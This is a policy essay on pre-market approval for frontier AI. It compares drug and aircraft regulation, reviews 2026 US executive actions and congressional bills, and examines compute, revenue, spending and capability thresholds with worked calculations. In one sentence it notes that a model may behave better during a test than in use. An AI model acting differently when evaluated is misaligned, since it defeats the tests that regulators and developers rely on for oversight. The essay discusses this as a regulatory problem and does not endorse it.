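# Fees and capability thresholds in pre-market approval of frontier AI and other high-risk technologies

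## What pre-market approval is, and where frontier AI stands

Pre-market approval bars a company from releasing a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and agreed to the release. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve new aircraft designs. Pesticides, many chemicals and nuclear reactors face similar rules. Several proposals would extend pre-market approval to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. As of 6 December 2026, no US federal law requires approval for a frontier model, but the federal government already influences releases without a statute, and several bills in Congress would give it formal powers.

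The American rule for drugs grew out of a disaster, which Salvador (2024) describes in *Certified Safe*. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, an antifreeze, and more than 100 people died before the FDA recovered the last of it. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended that period to 180 days and began to require proof that a drug worked.

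### One application, from start to finish

New medicines go through the usual steps of pre-market approval. The trigger comes after animal studies, when a firm wants to test a new molecule on people. US law then treats the molecule as an investigational new drug, and the firm must register it with the FDA. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials measure safety and effect in patients. According to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a study of whether drug-style regulation could work for AI, the regulator sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the firm.

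The firm then submits a new drug application, a very large file of trial results and manufacturing data, and normally pays a fee. An FDA team reviews the application in 6 to 10 months, during which inspectors can check what the firm has reported. The FDA then approves or refuses the drug. After approval, the FDA often orders further trials, collects reports of side effects, and can have the label changed or the drug taken off the market. Aircraft follow a similar path, except that the manufacturer and the FAA start talking at the design stage and work out together which ground and flight tests will show that the aircraft is safe.

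Much of the argument over such a regime concerns three design choices. The trigger threshold determines whether a product or company must go through review. The approval standard is the legal test the product must pass, which for an American drug means evidence of safety and effectiveness. The user fee is a charge on applicants or licence holders that pays for the regulator's work. Lawmakers can set each of these separately, but they interact. For instance, a low trigger threshold brings in many small products, so the agency needs more reviewers and more money to pay them.

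A reviewer can make two kinds of error. Wrongful approval lets through a product that does net harm, and wrongful refusal blocks or delays one that does net good. Suppose a heart drug would save 500 lives a year and kill 50 people a year through side effects. Each year it is refused or delayed, a net 450 more people die. If the drug would instead save 50 and kill 500, approving it would cause a net 450 deaths a year. The reviewer does not know in advance which kind of drug is under review. A stricter standard makes wrongful approval rarer and wrongful refusal more common. More trials can make both errors rarer, but they take time, and if the drug is good, the delay harms patients.

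The harm from releasing a dangerous drug is also easier to notice than the harm from delaying a useful one. Doctors in Oklahoma reported the first deaths from the Massengill drug within about a month, but people who die while a useful drug waits for review may never learn that it exists.

### Why the drug model may fit AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator can require a firm to test its product before going further, and it uses the test results to decide whether the firm may proceed, in whole or in part. Many AI rules have included testing without the power to withhold approval. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later repealed, required developers to report certain test results to the government, but no permission depended on them.

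A company that expects the regulator to set a higher standard than its own will run more tests. A drug company with more molecules in development also has good reason to keep the trust of an agency it will face again. Most of the cost of approval therefore comes from the experiments before the decision rather than from the application fee.

Pre-market approval depends on conditions that drug regulation has had most of a century to build. The product is identifiable, the firms are known, tests can measure the likely harms, and drugs are hard to develop or sell in secret. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet.

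Their first doubt is about what counts as the product. In drug law it is the molecule, which stays the same after approval, but an AI model may change. Other developers can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or build it into a larger system with extra tools, and either step can change how dangerous it is. A regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one that needs its own approval, and whether a new model that closely resembles an approved one needs any review. Evidence is also harder to pool, because reports about many differently modified models may not add up to a usable data set the way reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug do.

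A deeper difficulty is knowing what to test for. Drug reviewers know most of the ways a medicine can go wrong, and they have established measurements and statistics for harms such as liver damage. With frontier AI, people can name some harms but can't estimate their probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, works best on dangers the testers have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

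An unapproved AI model can be stolen and used, whereas there is little risk of this with a failed drug. A trained model is a file of numbers, called its weights, and a thief who copies the file has the working product whether or not a regulator approved it. The danger can therefore begin before release, which is an argument for controlling training as well as sale. Versions of a model may also reach small organizations with no compliance staff, or laboratories in countries where the rule does not apply. However, Carpenter and Ezell point out that the largest training runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice them.

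Even the drug system has trouble enforcing its rules. Firms made 85 commitments to do follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of them five years later, according to a count by Moore and Furberg that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval could still develop for AI out of lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting, as it did for drugs. A 1906 law let the government remove dangerous medicines from the market decades before it could veto new ones. They concede that learning from experience in this way has a serious weakness, because the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from. This weakness seems to me the central issue for anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously.

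Congress learned from a disaster that killed about a hundred people what the 1938 law needed. The case for licensing frontier models is based largely on much larger harms.

### A staged scheme borrowed from aircraft

Salvador answers several of these objections with a detailed procedure modeled on the FAA's certification of aircraft types. Salvador argues that airliners and frontier models go through similar stages: design, a very expensive build, testing, release and long use. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee each project through five phases, and the developer would need its consent to move from one to the next.

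| Phase | What happens | Key document |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer plans the model and consults the regulator informally | Report of the computing power it plans to use |
| Before training | The developer submits the design, training timeline, security measures and predicted abilities | Training authorization |
| Training | The regulator lists requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one | Certification basis and certification plan |
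| Compliance showing and finding | The developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies them | Deployment card with the legal conditions of release |
| Post-deployment | The developer keeps up the required safety and security measures | Instructions for continued safety |

A compute threshold, based on the amount of computing used in training, would decide which projects enter the approval process. The regulator could also call in a smaller project with an unusual design. In the most original step, Salvador would require developers to predict, before training, how each checkpoint (an intermediate version of the model saved during training) will perform. They would have to include margins of error and defend their reasoning. If the regulator could not verify that reasoning, it would be unlikely to authorize the training run.

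The early gate addresses theft well because the regulator can examine security before there is anything to steal. Salvador is less convincing on the definition of the product. The scheme covers the model but not the applications that others build on it, which can change the risk. Uncertainty about harm remains the biggest gap. Checkpoint predictions would show whether developers understand how fast a model's abilities are growing, but Salvador concedes that nobody yet has a comprehensive list of safety requirements or reliable experiments for demonstrating each one. A firm could also falsify its data or secretly use an unapproved model internally.

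Salvador justifies choosing the FAA by its safety record, counting two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft, so even a mature system with decades of test data can wrongly approve a product.

### Approval without a statute

Government testing of frontier models in the United States is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that does the testing, has no general legal power to make developers wait for its results. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and describes that as too little to assess models systematically.

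On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that called for a voluntary framework. One clause ruled out reading the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recounts events that soon cast doubt on that clause. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using the models even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said this was too complex to enforce and shut the models down. Fable returned some weeks later with tighter guardrails.

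OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. On 26 June it gave a small group of trusted partners access, which it said it did at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. By early December a White House body, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

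This practice has a reviewer and something close to a veto, but unlike a drug application, it gives developers no public standard to design toward and no established route of appeal. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

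Londoño calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress uses nearly the same description, but they disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Its main concern is that an administration could show favoritism, for example by letting one political party use a new model before an election and keeping it from the other.

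Londoño opposes FDA-style approval, expecting it to bring regulatory capture and political punishment of disfavored companies, but considers the informal version worse because a formal agency would have to give reasons and hear appeals. Londoño prefers a statute that covers only significant risks and puts limits on the regulators.

The evidence for a de facto veto is strong for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI itself said it limited the launch in response to a government request. The evidence that companies are punished for refusing tests is weaker. Londoño draws that lesson from the Fable episode, but also reports Anthropic's claim that it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. If that account is right, cooperating did not protect Anthropic, which is a different problem from retaliation for refusing tests.

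### Who could block a model under the bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three measures before Congress that would let the government block dangerous AI models. The MONITOR Act, which Sen. Adam Schiff announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the Commerce Secretary block releases that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and would have government evaluators test models before both internal use and public release. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, described the emergency power as a response to "serious and immediate danger" in her office's release, *Jacobs, Maloy,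 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet beforehand.

Under an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act by Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a state or federal attorney general could ask a judge to block a model that a private verifier had found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The July version relied heavily on disclosure. Its official summary, the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists transparency reports, incident reports and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

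The bills also differ on who should do the testing. The SAFE AI Act assigns it to government staff, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private assessors licensed by the government. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, favors IVOs because they can judge each developer's safety framework as practices change, without Congress having to write technical standards into law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry that does not yet exist.

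It also matters what happens when the regulator does nothing. A slow agency delays good models along with bad ones if developers need approval, as under MONITOR, but it may let a dangerous model through if the government can only block releases. The 1938 drug law, which gave the FDA 60 days to object, was closer to the second design. The Institute for Security and Technology finds a similar weakness in a proposed framework that makes CAISI evaluation mandatory but gives CAISI no power to stop a release. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

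## Thresholds set by computing power, spending and revenue

The number of releases an agency must keep up with depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Lawmakers mostly care about danger, but if a statute covered "dangerous models", a developer couldn't know whether it applied to a model until someone had built and studied that model. Lawmakers have therefore used proxies that are easier to measure, usually a compute threshold expressed in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Newer laws and bills add thresholds for the developer's revenue or spending.

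The Institute for Law & AI sets out the case for compute thresholds in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Capability tends to rise with training compute. A developer can estimate that compute before a training run starts, so it knows early whether the rule will apply, and an outsider can verify the estimate fairly easily. Capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that researchers could roughly forecast a model's performance from its compute and data, and that the largest runs were hard to hide, as Carpenter and Ezell also pointed out. The regulatory burden would also fall on the companies best able to bear it.

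The weakness of compute thresholds is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A rule that relies on two proxies can stop serving its purpose, particularly once companies start designing models to stay below the threshold.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute for a language model of the usual design is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4.

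Meta published the necessary figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold common in American laws. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

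A regulator can check the estimate of training compute against the chip time used. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision Meta used. Large runs typically achieve around 40% of that peak, which would give a total of 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two methods' results differ by about 15%, which matters only for a model very close to a threshold.

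However, the formula is easy to misapply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct result is about 3.3 × 10^24, well under the EU line. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model over the line.

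A statute must also specify which computing counts. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. The EU AI Act's preamble also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data. The simple formula leaves out reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so it increasingly gives only a lower bound.

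### The lines in law and in the bills

The EU has the lowest general compute threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because officials with few staff need a definite cutoff to decide which models to look at.

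President Biden's 2023 executive order set the American threshold of 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write a fuller definition, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California legislators used the 10^26 figure in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, when the order was no longer in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and all three states have now enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

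These state laws also sort companies by size. In California, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP has some duties, but only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a full safety framework. New York's legislature first passed a different test, based on computing costs above $100 million. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after agreeing on amendments that adopted California's revenue threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the three state laws as a common framework and finds that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, largely matched their definitions.

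The June draft differed in requiring a company to have a certain revenue even to count as a frontier developer. A company below that threshold could have trained a frontier model and owed nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

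The July FRONTIER text removed the revenue floor from the bottom tier. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Two higher tiers depend on the company's revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, which it must recalculate on the first day of every month. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Affiliates' revenue and spending are included.

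| Law or bill | Compute line | Test of company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in a year, for heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework if large |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Similar to California |
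| Illinois SB 315 | Same pattern as California | Same pattern as California | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and spending of $1 billion; revenue above $5 billion and spending of $10 billion | Transparency and incident reports; framework and yearly audit if large; licensed private assessor if very large |

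None of the laws in force requires approval before release. Their thresholds determine who must disclose and report, but a licensing statute could easily adopt them, and a badly set threshold would then have greater consequences.

The spending test in the U.S. House of Representatives text covers money paid for development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, whatever the accounting treatment. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by recording data costs as a long-term asset. Oddly, spending on security and safety tests moves a developer closer to the heavier tier, although this is unlikely to change anyone's decisions at a scale of $1 billion.

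A laboratory that had spent $4 billion over three years, trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and sold nothing would have had no frontier duties under the June draft. The July text only partly closed this loophole. The laboratory would have to meet the basic transparency and incident-reporting rules, but without revenue it would not count as "large", so it would not have to publish a safety framework or undergo an annual audit. Sales averaging a little under $17 million a year would put it in the large tier, whereas in California it would need $500 million in a single year.

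The July numbers are provisional. On 19 November, Rep. Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that neither the updated bill nor the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have to track federal and state thresholds at once.

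### How many models and companies the lines catch

The choice between a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and one of 10^26 substantially changes the regulator's workload. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. It also projects that more new models will cross these thresholds each year than the year before. The ranges are wide and rest on investment trends as of early 2025, but even 45 models would be a much larger caseload than a handful of flagship releases.

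Company tests shrink the group sharply. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies fall in the top FRONTIER tier. This unofficial estimate will change as revenues grow, but the number of models can rise into the hundreds while the number of companies with the heaviest duties stays in single digits.

A dispute in October 2026 concerned this difference. Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The forecasts support his claim that the threshold would cover more over time, but not that it would cover most of Silicon Valley. Even 306 models would come from a much smaller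 number of developers, many of which release several models each. Most startups build on other companies' models and never train one at that scale.

Whether those startups stay below the threshold depends on how the law treats fine-tuning. Suppose a startup downloads a model whose training took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds 10^22 of its own. It now has a frontier model if the original computing counts, but is far below the threshold if only its own does. Under the final version of SB 1047, a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model only if the additional training used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties once the modification uses roughly a third of the original model's training compute. The July FRONTIER definition includes the original run in the total but sets no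 minimum for the modification. Its separate definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the company itself used the computing, which would exclude the startup, but an explicit minimum would be safer.

### Why equal compute no longer means equal capability

Compute thresholds become less reliable as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months. An ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could therefore appear a little over two years later in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP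 would not cover. The estimate is for language modeling in general, and the compute needed for particular dangerous skills may fall at a different rate.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, also complicates thresholds based on computing power. In January 2025 DeepSeek used it to turn DeepSeek-V3 into R1, which was comparable to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Training V3 had taken about a third of the computing power that would meet the EU threshold, and the reinforcement learning added little to that. Most of the American definitions count reinforcement learning, so developers can't keep a training run out of the total by changing the method. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a particular skill far more than one used for general training, so two models with the same total can have very different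 abilities.

A threshold based on training compute leaves out the computing a model does when it is used. A "reasoning" model can produce thousands of intermediate steps before it answers, and a user who pays for more steps often gets a better result. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that, for several kinds of task, a developer could cut training compute about tenfold and make up the difference by using roughly ten to a hundred times more compute on each answer. What a model can do therefore depends partly on the budget of whoever is running it, who may be a customer the developer doesn't know.

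Caputo's main objection to existing laws is that a threshold based on training compute misses gains that come from elsewhere. Caputo wrote in January 2025, when several leading laboratories had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big training runs, and cited the limited supply of text as a possible reason. The world has an estimated 300 trillion tokens of text, and a typical leading model is trained on about 15 trillion. People still disagreed about whether training at larger scale was reaching its limits, but the objection applies even if bigger runs keep producing better models. Caputo would have regulators also watch data, the computing power used when models run, and advances in algorithms, and require more openness from developers.

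Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability at much lower cost. When DeepSeek released R1, it also used about 800,000 examples from the model to train several smaller ones. One of them started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, whose own training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests, yet its training compute was still well below both the European and the American thresholds. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The July FRONTIER definition has no such clause, and the operations used to train the larger model aren't part of the smaller one's training run.

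Thresholds can also miss narrow models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA sequences, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twenty times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order but a fiftieth of the general one. The July FRONTIER text's definition of a foundation model includes being "designed for generality of output", so the text would exclude a model like Evo 2 at any size if it did not meet that condition.

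Compute is still useful despite these examples, because small models usually trail the larger ones they learn from, and the companies with the most computing power also tend to use better algorithms first. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute as an initial filter for picking out models for closer study, not as a way to determine which safety measures a model needs. This seems the right role for it. Some harmless models can fall above the threshold as long as a later test releases them, but dangerous models below it are a bigger problem because nobody examines them.

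### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the trigger for regulation should depend on the developer rather than the model, using a test such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does between releases, including how it protects its weights, which experiments it runs, and how it uses a model internally before selling it. A rule tied to one model's training run handles these activities badly. A company at the frontier also tends to spend the savings from more efficient algorithms on more research, so its total spending remains informative even after the compute used to train any one model no longer is.

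A spending threshold is also less of a burden on small companies. A startup with $20 million knows it is far below $1 billion without estimating the FLOP used to train a model it bought from someone else.

A spending test can miss dangerous models and include low-risk ones. A small company can distill a capable model, or train a narrow one on biological data, for a tiny fraction of the FRONTIER spending threshold, while a large firm may spend billions on systems that recommend films. Companies can also restructure to avoid the threshold. The July text counts affiliates under common control, which covers simple subsidiaries, but a laboratory could license its work to a partner it doesn't control.

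Revenue is the weakest of these proxies for danger. It is useful for judging whether a company can afford an audit, and perhaps a fee. If regulators used it to decide which companies to examine, a well-funded laboratory with no customers would face lighter regulation than a less capable competitor with a successful product. Spending is a much better indicator of a company's ability to build a powerful model.

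How a law combines the tests may matter more than which ones it uses. In May 2024, California's SB 1047 covered any model that either exceeded 10^26 FLOP or could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The second test was meant to cover efficient models that needed less computing power. By the final version, legislators had replaced the performance test with a cost test and required a model to meet both, exceeding 10^26 FLOP and costing more than $100 million. The Institute for Law & AI notes that adding the cost test made no immediate difference, because a training run that size cost more than $100 million anyway. As computing became cheaper, though, the test would have exempted large models that cost less than that.

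Under the July FRONTIER text, a company must first cross the compute threshold, then the revenue threshold, then the spending threshold. Any developer that the compute threshold misses is therefore also left out of the company tiers. A developer that spent $20 billion on dozens of highly efficient models, each just under 10^26 FLOP, would not count as a frontier developer. Making very high spending an alternative way into the regime would fix this, and would cover few companies that a regulator would rather leave out.

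### Changing the numbers

Legislators can set a threshold in a statute or let an agency set it. A statutory threshold is harder to challenge in court but slow to change. Agencies can act faster and usually know more about the technology. But US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they are skeptical of agencies that claim major powers without a clear grant from Congress. A statute that explicitly lets an agency change a named threshold reduces the risk that a court will strike down the change.

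The European Commission has explicit power to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks in response to developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature has to make any change.

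The July FRONTIER text lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations.

There is a reasonable case for letting an agency raise thresholds but not lower them. This stops the agency from gradually extending its reach to companies that Congress never meant to cover, which is close to what Sacks fears. Small developers can also plan knowing that the threshold won't fall below today's level. Revenue and spending thresholds need to rise anyway to keep up with inflation.

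For compute, the rule fits badly with the bill's own instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold where it best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed for a given dangerous ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls about eightfold in the two years between reviews. An Under Secretary who found that models at 2 × 10^25 FLOP presented catastrophic risk could only leave the threshold at 10^26 and ask Congress to act. If the Under Secretary had already raised the threshold, repealing that regulation might restore 10^26, but nothing in the bill would allow a lower figure.

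Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch any model able to help someone build a biological weapon should fall as models need less computing power to gain that ability. One meant to examine the newest models because nobody understands them yet should rise with the frontier, since reviewers will have seen many models of the older size by then. The July text is written for the first purpose but gives the regulator a power suited to the second.

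A threshold that moves automatically could serve the second aim. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would make staffing much easier to plan. But the rule would stop covering older models because someone had trained a bigger one, even if the older models were still dangerous. Developers would also have to know the size of their competitors' largest runs, which companies often keep secret, so the regulator would need to collect those figures and publish the current threshold.

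## Thresholds set by what a model can do

A capability threshold depends on tests of the model itself, so it can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. A model that can break into a power grid's control systems crosses the threshold however little compute its training took. But developers can't run the tests until the model is at least partly trained, and the score depends on how well they run them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore keeps compute as the first filter and uses capability to help decide whether a model needs further safety measures before its developer goes ahead.

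### From a harm to a passing score

A regulator setting a capability threshold starts with a harm, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity, and then describes the ability that would make the harm much easier to cause. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives an example in a template for developers' safety policies. A model reaches the unacceptable tier if it can carry out attacks by itself at the level of sophistication and scale usually associated with governments, for about the cost of human experts or less. METR reasons that such attacks now take teams of skilled people, and a model that could replace those teams would remove much of that barrier.

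Because of the cost condition, a model can cross this line without changing. If an attack takes $50,000 of computing and a human team would charge $20,000, the model is below the threshold. It reaches the threshold once computing prices fall by 60%.

The regulator then has to choose a test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts capability tests into three kinds. Relative assessments compare models' benchmark scores, bottleneck assessments measure the skills that experts consider most relevant to the threat, and threat simulations test the model in a realistic scenario. Simulations come closest to the actual harm, but they take a lot of work, so testers may run too few to get a clear answer.

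The threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous once it succeeds in half of its attempts, and testers run 20 simulated attacks. A model that truly succeeds half the time will still score below 10 out of 20 about 41% of the time. If the regulator adds a safety margin of 3 and sets the threshold at 7 successes, such a model will score below it only about 6% of the time.

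Finally, the rule must specify what a developer has to do when its model reaches the threshold. The developer might have to protect the model's weights better or limit who can use the model. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to apply for approval.

### How a risk threshold differs

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be, which a capability threshold does not. The FAA's limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a rule limiting how many percentage points a system may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage.

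One proposal is to use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold. The regulator first chooses the acceptable risk, then maps the ways a model could lead to the harm, and finally looks for the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. For example, suppose a government will accept a rise of one percentage point in the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack. Analysts estimate that 20 groups attempt one each year and that each has a 0.1% chance of success, for a total of about 2%. The limit is then 3%, so the model may raise each group's chance to about 0.15%. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the model would raise each group's chance to that limit.

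Under the same risk threshold, a model with safeguards could be much more capable. If the developer's checks on users kept 18 of the 20 groups from using the model, those 18 would stay at 0.1% each, and the other two could reach 0.6% each before the total reached 3%.

However, nobody can count the groups or measure their chances with any confidence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends numerical estimates where modeling is possible, but finds that for some risks the error bars are unacceptably large and structured scenarios work better. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a company facing a risk threshold would have reason to produce low estimates. They advise regulators and companies to let risk thresholds inform but not determine decisions, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

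In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance when attackers have no access to the model. It can also lead a company to spend heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one, because it has no common unit for comparing them.

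### The tiers of the 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, combined compute and capability thresholds in the *Model Legislation* (2024) it offered to Congress. The draft would have created a federal agency and sorted AI systems into four tiers.

| Tier | What puts a system there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Final training run below 10^24 FLOP, as an initial rule | No duties |
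| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, and no higher tier applies | Registered training plan and monthly tests |
| High concern | An ability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | Agency to define within 12 months | Agency to write deployment requirements within 30 months |

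A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would start in the medium tier. It would register the location, purpose and maximum computing power, and then test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training, report the result and apply for a permit. The bill allowed the agency to charge a fee for the permit. A panel of three officials would evaluate the application within 60 days.

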